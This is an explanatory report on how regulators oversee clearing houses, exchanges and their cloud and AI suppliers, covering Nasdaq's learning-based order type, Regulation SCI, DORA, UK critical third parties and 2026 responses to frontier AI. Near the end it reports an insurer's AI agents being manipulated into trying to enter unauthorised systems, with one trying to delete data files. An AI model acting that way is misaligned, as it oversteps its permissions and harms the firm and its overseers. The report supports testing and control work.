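
OCC has still not switched to its new clearing system, Ovation. In October 2023, industry-wide testing was planned for 2024 (FOW, 2023), and OCC later planned to launch the system in 2025. By June 2025, it had delayed the launch and closed the external test environment (OCC, *2025 Updates*, 2025). OCC expected to reopen the test environment in the fourth quarter of 2025, then moved the reopening to the second quarter of 2026 (OCC, 2025).

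OCC's chief executive, Andrej Bolkovic, wrote in *A Message from Leadership* that the company was putting accuracy and operability ahead of speed. OCC could wait because ENCORE was handling the volume, clearing a record 15.3 billion contracts in 2025, including more than 100 million on each of two days.

In June 2025, OCC promised that all functions would be available when testing resumed. But OCC's *Ovation External Testing Functionality* (2026), a list from August, shows that some functions, including the margin screens and reports, would not be available until three months into testing. ASX also opened test stages with missing functions during its first CHESS replacement. The gap at OCC is smaller and OCC disclosed it, but margin is central to a clearing house's work, and late delivery leaves members less time to find errors in it.

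Members can compare the results of the old and new systems in a parallel test that opened on 21 September 2026 and runs through January 2027. According to its *Testing and Certification Information*, OCC plans to go live on 12 April 2027, which would be almost four and a half years after the SEC's notice. OCC will use the test results to judge whether the market is ready, so the best evidence about the new system will come long after the SEC reviewed the cloud design.

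### An order type with a learning model inside

In December 2022, Nasdaq filed for a much smaller change, but it put machine learning into the rules of an exchange. An exchange must file a proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The exchange must show that the proposal is consistent with securities law.

The filing concerned the Midpoint Extended Life Order, or M-ELO, which Nasdaq introduced in 2018 for investors who care more about price than speed. It is a hidden order priced halfway between the best buying and selling prices in the market. If those are $10.00 and $10.02, the order trades at $10.01. It can trade only after a holding period, and only with other orders that have also waited. The wait discourages fast traders who want to sell just before the price falls.

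A long wait may cause the investor to miss a trade. Nasdaq cut the holding period from half a second to 10 milliseconds in 2020. It then proposed Dynamic M-ELO, a version in which a model would vary the period for each stock.

The model uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries different actions, scores the results and adjusts its future choices. Nasdaq trained it to increase the fill rate (how often orders trade) and reduce mark-outs (how far the price moves after a trade). The model uses 142 kinds of data. It tends to lengthen the holding period when prices are more volatile and shorten it when trades are larger.

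The rule confines the model's choices, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023):

| Setting | Limit |
|---|---|
| Holding period at the start of the day | 1.25 milliseconds |
| Normal range | 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds |
| Time between changes | 30 seconds |
| Size of a change | 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds |
| Holding period when a share's price is extremely unstable | 12 milliseconds, for at least 750 milliseconds |
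| Holding period if the model's signal fails to arrive | 12 milliseconds until the signal returns |

In normal conditions, the model can therefore choose from only ten values. Going from 1.25 milliseconds to the maximum takes three changes and at least 90 seconds.

Nasdaq uses a fixed test to decide when a share is extremely unstable. Each time the best prices change, it measures how far the midpoint has moved in the last three seconds and compares this with a threshold at which about 1% of the previous day's trading would have counted as unstable. If the threshold is 3 cents and the midpoint has ranged over 5 cents, the 12-millisecond wait begins at once, whatever wait the model has set. The same wait applies if the signal is missing, so a broken model leaves investors with more protection and slower trades.

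### How the SEC treated retraining

Nasdaq planned to retrain the model on recent market data every week, outside trading hours. Retraining changes the weight the model gives to each kind of data. Between retrainings, the model should make the same decision under the same conditions.

The SEC requires Nasdaq to submit a new filing before it changes the 142 kinds of data, the range of holding periods, the size or frequency of adjustments, or the rules for unstable prices. Nasdaq can change the weights without filing because the approved rule already states the purpose and limits of retraining.

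Nasdaq also made several commitments:

- It will use a retrained model only if that model performs better than the current one.
- It will keep every version and show them to the SEC on request.
- It will warn traders before using a version that it expects to change fill rates or mark-outs by 10% or more.
- It will publish monthly figures, including how often holding periods change.

The 10% warning compares each version only with the one before, so it can miss gradual change. If four retrainings in a row each cut the fill rate by 5% but improved mark-outs enough to count as better overall, the fill rate would end up 18.5% lower without triggering a warning. Traders could still notice the decline in the monthly figures, but they would have to look for it.

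### What commenters objected to

Most of the criticism came from R.T. Leuchtkafer, who wrote four comment letters. He and another commenter, Joseph Saluzzi of the brokerage firm Themis, wanted Nasdaq to disclose all the data the model would use. Both pointed out that a rival exchange, IEX, had published how its price-prediction formula worked. Nasdaq responded by listing the 142 kinds of data. After Leuchtkafer called the list vague and confusing, Nasdaq expanded its explanations.

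Leuchtkafer also argued that the model would exercise discretion. An exchange must match orders by established rules, whereas a broker may use judgement. Dynamic M-ELO could treat the same order differently in August than in May, even in identical market conditions, because Nasdaq would have retrained the model in between. Nasdaq replied that the model follows a mathematical procedure that it cannot depart from, and that exchanges already use randomised timers. The SEC agreed with Nasdaq because the procedures are in place before each trading day begins.

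That answer resolves the legal question better than the practical one. The SEC conceded that the model's complexity made its full details "not readily intelligible", and that neither Nasdaq nor traders could easily predict a particular holding period. It approved the model because it could understand the model's goals and limits.

The third dispute was about fairness. Nasdaq had used its own simulations to compare results for the firms responsible for more than 95% of M-ELO activity, and found that all of them would have gained. Leuchtkafer asked about the rest. Nasdaq then ran further simulations for the least active firms and reported that their results varied more, but that each would have had the same or a better fill rate.

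The main claim was a 31.7% improvement over the fixed 10-millisecond wait. This figure is the sum of a 20.3% rise in fill rates and an 11.4% fall in mark-outs. The two percentages measure different things, so no trader would see a gain equal to their sum.

The SEC approved the order type on 7 September 2023, after 260 days and two amendments. The comments led Nasdaq to disclose more and test for bias more thoroughly, although its last amendment did not change how the order type worked. The stakes were low because the existing M-ELOs made up about 0.12% of US share trading by value in July 2023 and nobody has to use them. Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, discussed the coming launch with investors in October 2023, according to Markets Media's *Nasdaq Ready to Roll Out Its First AI-Powered Order Type*. Nasdaq introduced the order type in 2024.

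The SEC could accept a model it did not fully understand because the worst the model could do was choose a bad waiting time of a few milliseconds. An AI agent that can write code or send instructions to other systems has no comparable limit unless its operator builds one, for example by giving it a short list of permitted actions. Nasdaq also controlled when its model changed and kept the old versions, but an operator that rents a model from an AI developer may not be able to do either.

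### Risk models in Europe

Under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation, a clearing house must obtain independent validation of the models it uses to calculate margin and other protection against a member's default. Before adopting a significant change to them, it also needs approval from its national supervisor and the European Securities and Markets Authority. The SEC likewise requires clearing houses to have their main risk models validated every year by someone free from the developers' influence. It did not rely on such a validator for Dynamic M-ELO, for which Nasdaq supplied both the model and the tests. A validator could have tested the model on data that Nasdaq did not choose, which would have directly answered Leuchtkafer's question about the missing firms. Weekly retraining would be awkward under the European procedure, because the clearing house and its supervisors would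 have to decide which new weights counted as a significant change. They could agree limits in advance, as the SEC did with Nasdaq, but an error in margin can leave a clearing house without enough money when a member fails.

### What Regulation SCI requires

Both approval procedures deal with a proposed change, while Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) applies all the time. The SEC adopted it in 2014, and companies had to comply from November 2015. It covers exchanges, clearing houses and some large private trading venues, among others. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Major New Cybersecurity Rules for Market Participants* (2023) describes it as covering most self-regulatory organisations, which write and enforce rules for their own members.

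The regulation applies to systems that directly support trading, clearing and settlement, order routing, market data, market regulation or surveillance. Its security requirements also cover other systems that an intruder could use to threaten these. Companies need policies to ensure that their systems are secure, reliable and have enough capacity, and they must stress-test those systems. After a wide-scale disruption, they should aim to restore the most critical systems within two hours and trading by the next business day.

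The main reporting and testing duties follow a timetable:

| Duty | Timing |
|---|---|
| Tell the SEC about a system failure, an intrusion or a system that breaks the rules | Immediately, with a written notice within 24 hours |
| Report failures and intrusions with little or no effect | Every quarter |
| Report completed, current and planned material changes | Every quarter |
| Test recovery plans with selected members | At least once a year |
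| Have objective, experienced staff or outsiders review the systems | At least once a year |
| Try to break into the systems as an attacker would | At least every three years |

The company must also correct the problem and tell affected members about it. Its annual review goes to senior managers, then to the board and the SEC.

Regulation SCI does not require a company to get the SEC's approval before changing a system. The company writes its own criteria for which changes are material, and it may finish a quick change before the next quarterly report is due. The rule is therefore much less useful for stopping a bad launch than for finding out about one.

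Nasdaq accepted that Regulation SCI covers the systems that develop and retrain its M-ELO model, as well as the one that sets the holding periods. That is sensible, because a fault in retraining could damage the live model even if nobody changed the exchange's code. It is less clear whether the regulation covers other AI tools. OCC (2026) announced in September that it had launched an AI agent to investigate security problems. Such a tool does not clear trades, but an intruder who took control of it could threaten the clearing systems if it has access to them. A coding assistant may fit the rule's definition less well, even when it writes software for the core systems.

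### Penalties for poor backups and late reports

The SEC first charged companies with breaking Regulation SCI in March 2018, when the New York Stock Exchange and two sister exchanges agreed to pay $14 million. Two of the exchanges had lacked reasonably designed backup and recovery capabilities. The penalty also covered wrongly imposing a market-wide trading halt, describing prices as "automated" during serious system problems, and limiting price movements on a volatile day in August 2015 without a rule that allowed it. The SEC did not say how much of the penalty was for the poor backups.

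The exchanges' parent, Intercontinental Exchange, paid $10 million in May 2024 because nine subsidiaries, including the New York Stock Exchange, had failed to notify the SEC immediately of a possible intrusion. Another company had warned Intercontinental Exchange in April 2021 that its virtual private network, which staff used to connect from outside, might have been breached. Its security team found malicious code on one device but waited several days before telling the subsidiaries' legal and compliance staff. The subsidiaries therefore had not reported the intrusion when the SEC contacted them while looking into similar attacks elsewhere.

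The company concluded after four days that the intrusion had a minimal effect. Two SEC commissioners thought $10 million was out of proportion for one late report of such an event. The case for a penalty is that nobody knew the effect on the first day, when a warning could have helped other exchanges check their own networks. As with Vocalink, the regulator could prove a breach of the rules without proving that users had suffered harm.

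The SEC can also penalize a company for breaking an approved rule that the company itself proposed. Hedgeweek reported that OCC agreed to pay the SEC $17 million for failing, at times between October 2019 and May 2021, to comply with its approved rule on stress tests and its clearing fund, a pool of members' money that covers losses. In 2019 OCC had paid penalties for, among other things, changing important risk policies without the SEC's approval. The numerical limits on Dynamic M-ELO would be even easier to enforce, because a record of a 3-millisecond holding period in normal conditions would be enough to show a breach.

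### A withdrawn revision and guidance on AI

In March 2023 the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to more companies, including the largest brokers, and tightening its requirements for cybersecurity and outside suppliers. The SEC said in a fact sheet that it wanted the rule to reflect changes in technology and trading. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others, leaving the 2014 duties in place. Exchanges and clearing houses are still responsible for systems that suppliers run for them, but the more detailed rules proposed for managing those suppliers did not take effect.

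The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US derivatives exchanges and clearing houses, including part of OCC's business. In December 2024, CFTC staff published an advisory on AI. They described possible uses, such as matching orders, watching for market abuse and helping with settlement, and reminded companies that existing rules still apply when an outside supplier provides the AI. The advisory created no new duties, but staff asked companies to assess the risks and update their policies and controls where necessary.

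An existing CFTC rule could matter more than the advisory. It requires derivatives exchanges and clearing houses to give the agency timely advance notice of material planned changes to automated systems that may affect those systems' reliability, security or capacity. They do not need approval, but CFTC staff can ask questions before the change takes effect. As under Regulation SCI, the company is the first to judge whether a change is material, and it could easily decide that moving to a new version of an AI model it already uses is not material.

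## Overseeing the suppliers: cloud companies and AI developers

The SEC could influence OCC's cloud company only through OCC's contract. The European Union and the United Kingdom give financial regulators direct powers over suppliers that many financial firms depend on. UK law calls these suppliers critical third parties. Both regimes now cover the largest cloud companies, but neither yet covers a company whose main business is developing AI models.

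### When many firms share one supplier

On 20 October 2025 a fault at AWS data centres in Virginia disrupted online services in many countries. Amazon traced it to software that maintains network addresses, which had left the address of a widely used database blank. The fault caused problems with online banking at Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland and on the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood, and none of these firms could repair it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, the October cloud outage affected many financial firms and showed how much UK finance depends on a few suppliers.

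A supervisor who examines each firm separately can miss this risk. Suppose ten payment companies each have an outage on one day in 1,000. Each company's own record would look the same whether the outages were independent or all came from one shared supplier. But independent outages would practically never hit all ten companies on the same day, while outages at a shared supplier would do so about once every three years.

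Their recovery plans can also conflict. Ten companies might each plan to move to the supplier's second region, where each would need 100 units of computing power. If that region has 400 units to spare, only four can move there at once, but a supervisor who reviewed the plans one at a time could approve all ten. Impact tolerances have a similar weakness, because an operator may assume that its users could turn to a rival that runs on the same cloud.

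According to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026), outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under the EU's rules. Suppliers are therefore an important source of failures, though a supplier's failure may affect only one customer.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025. It requires financial companies to manage technology risks, test their resilience and report incidents. It also allows the EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets to designate technology suppliers as critical.

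The authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025. They started with the registers in which financial companies list their technology contracts, then assessed the suppliers with national supervisors, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Suppliers that the authorities considered critical could object before the final decision. The Act itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), sets four criteria:

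- how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services
- how important its financial customers are
- how far those customers rely on it for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace.

*Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, from Reuters, lists the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg among the 19 technology providers the EU named as critical to finance. London Stock Exchange Group is also on the list, so a company can both run market infrastructure and be a critical supplier to other firms.

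One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier and can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and make recommendations. The supplier then has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't, according to *Article 42 Follow-up by competent authorities* (2022), Springlex's online copy of that part of the Act. If the supplier doesn't reply, the lead overseer must say so publicly.

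Article 35 of the Act also allows daily penalties of up to 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months (Springlex, 2022). For a supplier with annual turnover of €100 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day and €500 million in total. But the authority can use these penalties only to enforce its demands for information, inspections and progress reports, not to make a supplier carry out a recommendation.

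If a supplier refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial companies to suspend or end their use of the service, which puts much of the burden on the customers. Inspections outside the EU need the supplier's consent, and the foreign authority must not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud companies could still be limited even though the list included some EU subsidiaries.

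### What the UK can demand

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation. It considers whether a supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The UK regime, unlike the EU's, can cover suppliers outside technology. The Treasury gives a candidate three months to respond and then has up to three months to decide, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*.

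The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. Oversight applies only to the systemic services they provide to the financial sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

These suppliers must follow six broad rules of conduct, which include acting prudently and being open with regulators. More detailed rules cover governance, supply chains, cybersecurity, incidents and changes to systems. The suppliers must also test their resilience and assess themselves regularly, Tech Monitor reported.

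The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee the suppliers. The regulators can make rules, gather information and take enforcement action, and they have set expectations for reports by outside experts, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. The law also lets them give suppliers binding directions, so the UK regime is stronger on paper than the EU's, which uses recommendations.

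Morrison Foerster lists three sanctions: public censure, conditions on a supplier's services, and a ban on serving financial firms. It does not list fines. The Bank could fine Vocalink, also a technology supplier, because Vocalink falls under the separate regime for payment systems. A complete ban on AWS would cause the disruption the regulators want to prevent, much as closing ASX would have in Australia, so directions and conditions are likely to matter more.

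Neither the EU nor the UK regime requires suppliers to get approval before every important change, and both leave financial firms responsible for the suppliers they choose. It is too early to judge the results. EU oversight became fully operational in January 2026, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), and UK oversight began six months later.

### Three ways to obtain a model

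No specialist AI developer was on the EU list by 3 December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a Paris conference the day before, officials indicated that such developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who helps lead the EU's oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime, but there was no timetable.

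The UK has not designated a specialist AI developer either. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, said the government might one day need to consider it. The committee had already called for the Treasury to designate major AI suppliers by the end of 2026. The Treasury expects to designate more suppliers, but "only a small number".

For now, the regulators' reach depends on how an operator obtains its model:

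| Source of the model | Supplier that regulators can oversee directly | What they cannot oversee directly |
|---|---|---|
| A designated cloud company | The cloud company, for services within the regime | A separate developer's training and testing of the model |
| The AI developer | None | The developer's entire service |
| Software from another supplier | That supplier, if it is designated | The developer, which the operator may not even know about |

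Suppose a clearing house uses a model to sort failed settlement instructions by urgency, and buys it through a designated cloud company. Regulators can examine the cloud service's backups, security and capacity. But the cloud company may keep the service running as promised even if the developer updates the model and it starts to label urgent instructions as routine.

Even a cloud company that sells its own group's models may be only partly covered. The UK designates legal entities, so its designation of Google Cloud EMEA Limited does not automatically extend to the Google staff who train Gemini.

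A clearing house that buys directly from a developer has to rely mainly on its contract. DORA affects these developers indirectly, by requiring financial companies to check their suppliers and include certain terms in contracts. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) tells technology suppliers to expect closer scrutiny of their cybersecurity, resilience and subcontractors. A large exchange may be able to negotiate better terms than a small broker, but neither can see how the developer's failure would affect everyone else.

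### Whether a new model version is reportable

Neither regime clearly requires a new version of a model to be reported. The UK's rules on system changes would require a designated cloud company to manage the update properly if the AI service fell within the UK regime. But the company's duty to report incidents would probably apply only if something went wrong. A developer outside the regime has neither duty.

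DORA requires financial companies to test and approve changes to their own systems, and to tell their supervisors about planned technology contracts for critical or important functions. A new version supplied under an existing contract may not count as a new arrangement, so companies may not have to report it. The reporting rules that UK operators must follow from March 2027 leave a similar gap.

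An operator can protect itself partly by contract. If it needs eight weeks to test and approve a new version, it should insist on at least eight weeks' notice and on access to the old version during that time. Otherwise, if the new version failed a test, the operator would have to use a model it doesn't trust or go without one.

Supervisors could also define a reportable change by its effect, as in Nasdaq's 10% warning for retrained models. An operator could set a similar threshold for the model's error rate on a fixed set of cases. It could compare every new version with the one it first approved, so that small changes could not add up unnoticed. It would also need a second set of cases that the developer had never seen, in case the model had been trained on the first.

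### Outside auditors for AI developers

AI developers face other duties, most of them new and few written with clearing or payments in mind:

| Measure | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| White House accord, voluntary | Form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors | By 31 December 2026 |
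| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |

The six companies that agreed to the White House deadline are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, the auditors may have little to measure a company against except its own policies, which was also a weakness of Consultant A's review of Vocalink.

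The state laws are binding, but the penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of powerful models to assess and reduce possible risks. The European Commission first used its enforcement powers under the Act in August 2026, when it demanded information on security, safety and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers have also made voluntary promises, such as the commitment to shutdown mechanisms in November's Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) reports in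 *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that a French safety group said the call lacked effective means of enforcement.

An audit under these measures could be useful to a financial supervisor, particularly if it covered the developer's security and its control over model releases. But a developer could have good safeguards against misuse of its models and still give customers too little notice of a new version. A clearing house also needs evidence about outages, spare capacity and how the model performs on the clearing house's own tasks. An audit would help financial supervisors only if they could see the findings, including any the developer would prefer to keep private.

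### Should regulators designate AI developers?

The Cambridge survey found that financial firms depend on very few AI developers, which is the main reason to designate them. The European Central Bank has recommended that financial companies map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and prepare alternatives, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. But a company can't tell from mapping its own suppliers whether other companies have chosen the same alternative. A regulator with direct powers could ask a developer, on behalf of all its financial customers, about its capacity, incidents and planned changes.

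A widely used service is not necessarily critical. If a coding assistant stops for a day, programmers write less software, but trades still settle. Many firms are still testing AI agents or use them for tasks that staff could take over. Designating an AI developer as critical too early would occupy regulators' limited technical staff with a supplier whose failure might do little harm to the financial system.

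The regimes also deal better with interruptions than with bad output. A coding model that never goes offline could still introduce the same security flaw into software at ten operators. Financial regulators would need to examine how the developer tests its models, which requires different skills from inspecting a data centre. They would also have to coordinate with the officials who enforce the AI Act, or developers could have to answer the same questions several times, as ASX did.

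Customers might mistake designation for approval, which could be one reason developers are interested in being designated. The UK Treasury has tried to prevent this misunderstanding by stating that designation implies no judgement about a supplier's quality, security or reliability.

The case for designation becomes strong once losing one developer's model would stop critical services at several operators, or once those operators could not detect and correct the model's errors in time. The regulators will need good registers to know when either condition is met. Suppose 100 operators use the same model for critical work, with 20 buying it from the developer, 50 buying it through cloud companies and 30 using it inside other software. A count of direct contracts with the developer would find only 20 of them.

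## How financial supervisors applied their rules to frontier AI in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. No financial regulator supervised Anthropic directly, so supervisors turned to the companies they did oversee. Over the next six months they issued letters, statements and warnings, mostly about how existing rules applied to frontier AI.

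Financial supervisors faced two problems. Attackers could use models like Mythos against financial firms, and the firms were putting AI into their own operations, where it might fail or do something nobody had authorised. Mythos drew most of the attention to attackers, though supervisors' existing rules may fit that problem better than they fit the risks from firms' own AI.

### Why faster attacks lead to riskier changes

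In a June speech, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, Elderson (2026), vice-chair of the European Central Bank's (ECB) supervisory board, said that models like Mythos can find software flaws much faster than earlier tools and combine several minor ones into a serious attack. They can also study a patch, the software update that repairs a flaw, and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The ESRB, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, says in its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) that human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a usable attack, but frontier models can do it in minutes or hours.

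Defenders can use the same models, but the flaws they find create more work. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, according to the banking trade body UK Finance (2026), so most of the checking and repair was still to be done.

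A financial firm normally tests a patch before installing it. The ESRB warned that if too many critical patches arrive at once, firms may have to choose between staying exposed to attack and risking outages by testing less.

Suppose a clearing house installs 20 patches a month, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of disrupting its service. The chance of at least one disruption in a month is about 10%. With 200 patches a month, it rises to 63%. If the clearing house also tests less and the risk from each patch doubles, the chance of at least one disruption reaches 87%.

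Attackers with frontier AI leave operators less time to apply their usual controls to technology changes. ASX's independent expert had to report at least 14 days before the new clearing system went live, but an operator can't wait that long to repair a flaw that attackers may exploit the same day. It needs quicker safeguards, such as automated tests and a practised way to remove a bad patch.

### Australia's letter and CPS 230

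The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, but not ASX. On 30 April 2026 it sent every firm it supervises a letter about AI. APRA (2026) named Mythos as a source of new cyber threats, but based most of the letter on a review of large firms in late 2025, before the model was released. The letter is therefore mainly evidence about firms' own use of AI.

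APRA found that many boards were keen on the benefits of AI but relied too much on suppliers' presentations. Firms tended to treat AI as "just another technology", and few monitored continuously whether their models' behaviour had changed. AI-assisted programming was straining the controls on software releases. Some firms depended heavily on one supplier, and few had tested how they would leave a critical supplier. Many relied on written policies and later checks to keep staff from using unapproved tools, when they could have blocked the tools. APRA did not say how many firms had each weakness, so its letter is more useful for identifying weaknesses than for judging how common they are.

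The main standard behind the letter is CPS 230, which took effect in July 2025. It requires a company to control its operational risks, keep critical operations running through severe disruption and manage the suppliers it depends on. For each critical operation, the board approves limits on how long a disruption may last and how much data the company may lose, and sets the minimum service it must provide during the disruption. The time limit resembles a UK impact tolerance. According to *Not so fast*, a briefing by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, the standard has applied to all contracted service providers since 1 July 2026.

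APRA applied these general duties to AI as follows:

| Subject | CPS 230 | APRA's letter on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Critical operations | Keep disruption within approved limits | Have a credible fallback wherever AI supports the operation |
| Suppliers | Identify the important ones and manage their risks | Trace the supply chain back to the model and check whether switching is feasible |
| Controls | Test regularly that they work | Monitor AI continuously, in proportion to its importance |
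| Board | Take ultimate responsibility for operational risk | Understand AI well enough to challenge managers |

APRA said that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Clayton Utz, argued in *APRA's AI letter* that APRA's expectations went "materially beyond" the wording of the existing standards. Law firms have an interest in telling clients that they need to do more, but the argument has some merit. APRA expects a fallback for any AI that a critical operation depends on, which the existing duty to keep that operation running already implies. It also expects an inventory of every AI tool and use, and a duty to keep one is harder to find in CPS 230.

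APRA published final amendments to CPS 230 on the same day as the letter. APRA says it opened consultation on them in December 2025, so they did not begin as a response to Mythos.

CPS 230 has much the same gap for new model versions as the UK and EU rules, because the duty to notify APRA about suppliers applies when a company signs or materially changes an agreement for a service that supports a critical operation. In its letter, APRA narrows the gap by expecting companies to know about material changes to the models they use, but it does not ask them to report every such change.

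### Britain's statement and Europe's deadline

The Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May. It concerned attackers, and it covered market infrastructure as well as banks and insurers. The FCA and the other two authorities wrote that frontier models' cyber skills already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner. They wanted firms to act in five areas:

- **Governance:** boards should understand the threat and fund the response, taking account of old systems that suppliers no longer support.
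- **Flaws in software:** firms should find, rank and repair them faster and in larger numbers, without causing new operational problems.
- **Suppliers:** firms should know which outside services and open-source components they use, and be ready to repair flaws in them at scale.
- **Protection:** firms should restrict access to systems and data, and consider defences that use AI.
- **Recovery:** firms should be able to respond to disruption and recover quickly.

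The authorities said in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations, and they set no deadline. A clearing house would not break a rule by ignoring the statement, although it might break the existing resilience rules if its defences or recovery plans were inadequate. The statement was far harder to enforce than the Bank's direction to Vocalink.

The ECB began with similar encouragement. On 13 May, Elderson said that euro area banks' lack of access to Mythos was "not an excuse for inaction", according to Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Large US banks had early access and were rushing to fix the weaknesses they found.

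In his June speech, Elderson said that more than 85% of the banks the ECB supervises used AI. He also explained why capital cannot protect a bank from this kind of failure. In 2023 ransomware hit the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets, and disrupted the settlement of US government bonds. The bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations. One bank with a limited number of trades could fall back on a courier, but a clearing house could hardly serve a whole market that way.

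A month later, Buch (2026), the chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told the chief executives of the largest euro area banks in a letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, to submit an action plan by 31 October. Each plan had to include specific measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. The ECB would discuss each plan with the bank, monitor progress and compare all the plans to find common weaknesses. It based the request on DORA, the EU's resilience law, rather than a new rule, but the law firm A&O Shearman, in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, called the letter a material escalation of supervisors' expectations.

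Supervisors can check whether a plan has arrived, but Vocalink's example shows that a company can complete a plan without fixing the underlying weaknesses. Repairing a known fault is better evidence of progress than writing a new plan, and the ECB had earlier findings to compare the plans with. In 2024 it tested how 109 banks would respond to a cyberattack, and by June 2026 the banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the problems it found. The letter told them to deal with open findings on technology and security without delay.

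In return, the ECB postponed banks' annual technology questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting inspections and less urgent repairs, so that their staff could concentrate on the threat. ASX's regulators had made much less effort to limit its regulatory burden before the 2025 inquiry.

The ECB sent its letter only to banks. In its warning published the same day, the ESRB also called on authorities to make sure that payment systems, settlement systems and other market infrastructure were adequately protected. The ESRB cannot force anyone to do this. It had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reported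 that the EU's three financial supervisory authorities were meanwhile working with national supervisors to clarify what the existing rules required.

### International guidance on firms' own AI

International bodies focused more on firms' own use of AI. IOSCO published an AI supervisory toolkit in May. Securities regulators can use it when they examine firms, but it does not bind the firms.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) went into more detail about what firms should do. It published draft practices in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June, and the final version on 15 October. Four of the 12 practices concern how a firm governs AI as a whole. The other eight cover the life of an AI system, from assessing its risks and choosing a model to monitoring its performance, supervising it and managing its supplier.

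One case in the final report shows why agents need separate attention. A large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). That result supports testing agents against deliberate misuse before a go-live decision. Denying agents the ability to delete important files would be safer still, just as Nasdaq limits the waiting times its trading model can choose.

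All 12 practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, asked the FSB not to let the practices and case studies become prescriptive rules, and welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI can also create risks (GFMA, 2026). Flexibility is useful when firms use AI for such different purposes, but an operator could follow a practice such as "maintain effective human supervision" by having one employee approve hundreds of decisions an hour. A supervisor would need to ask how many errors the employee catches.

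After the consultation, the FSB added more on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. The final report came about four months after the draft. *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden, 2026), reported that by 2024 the length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling about every four months. Detailed advice about one generation of models would soon be out of date, so international guidance has to concern outcomes and responsibilities.

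### The dispute over "wait and see"

In January 2026, before Mythos appeared, the Treasury Committee accused UK regulators and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in financial services. The committee, which had held an inquiry into the subject, wanted stress tests designed for AI and clearer guidance from the FCA on how its rules applied to AI.

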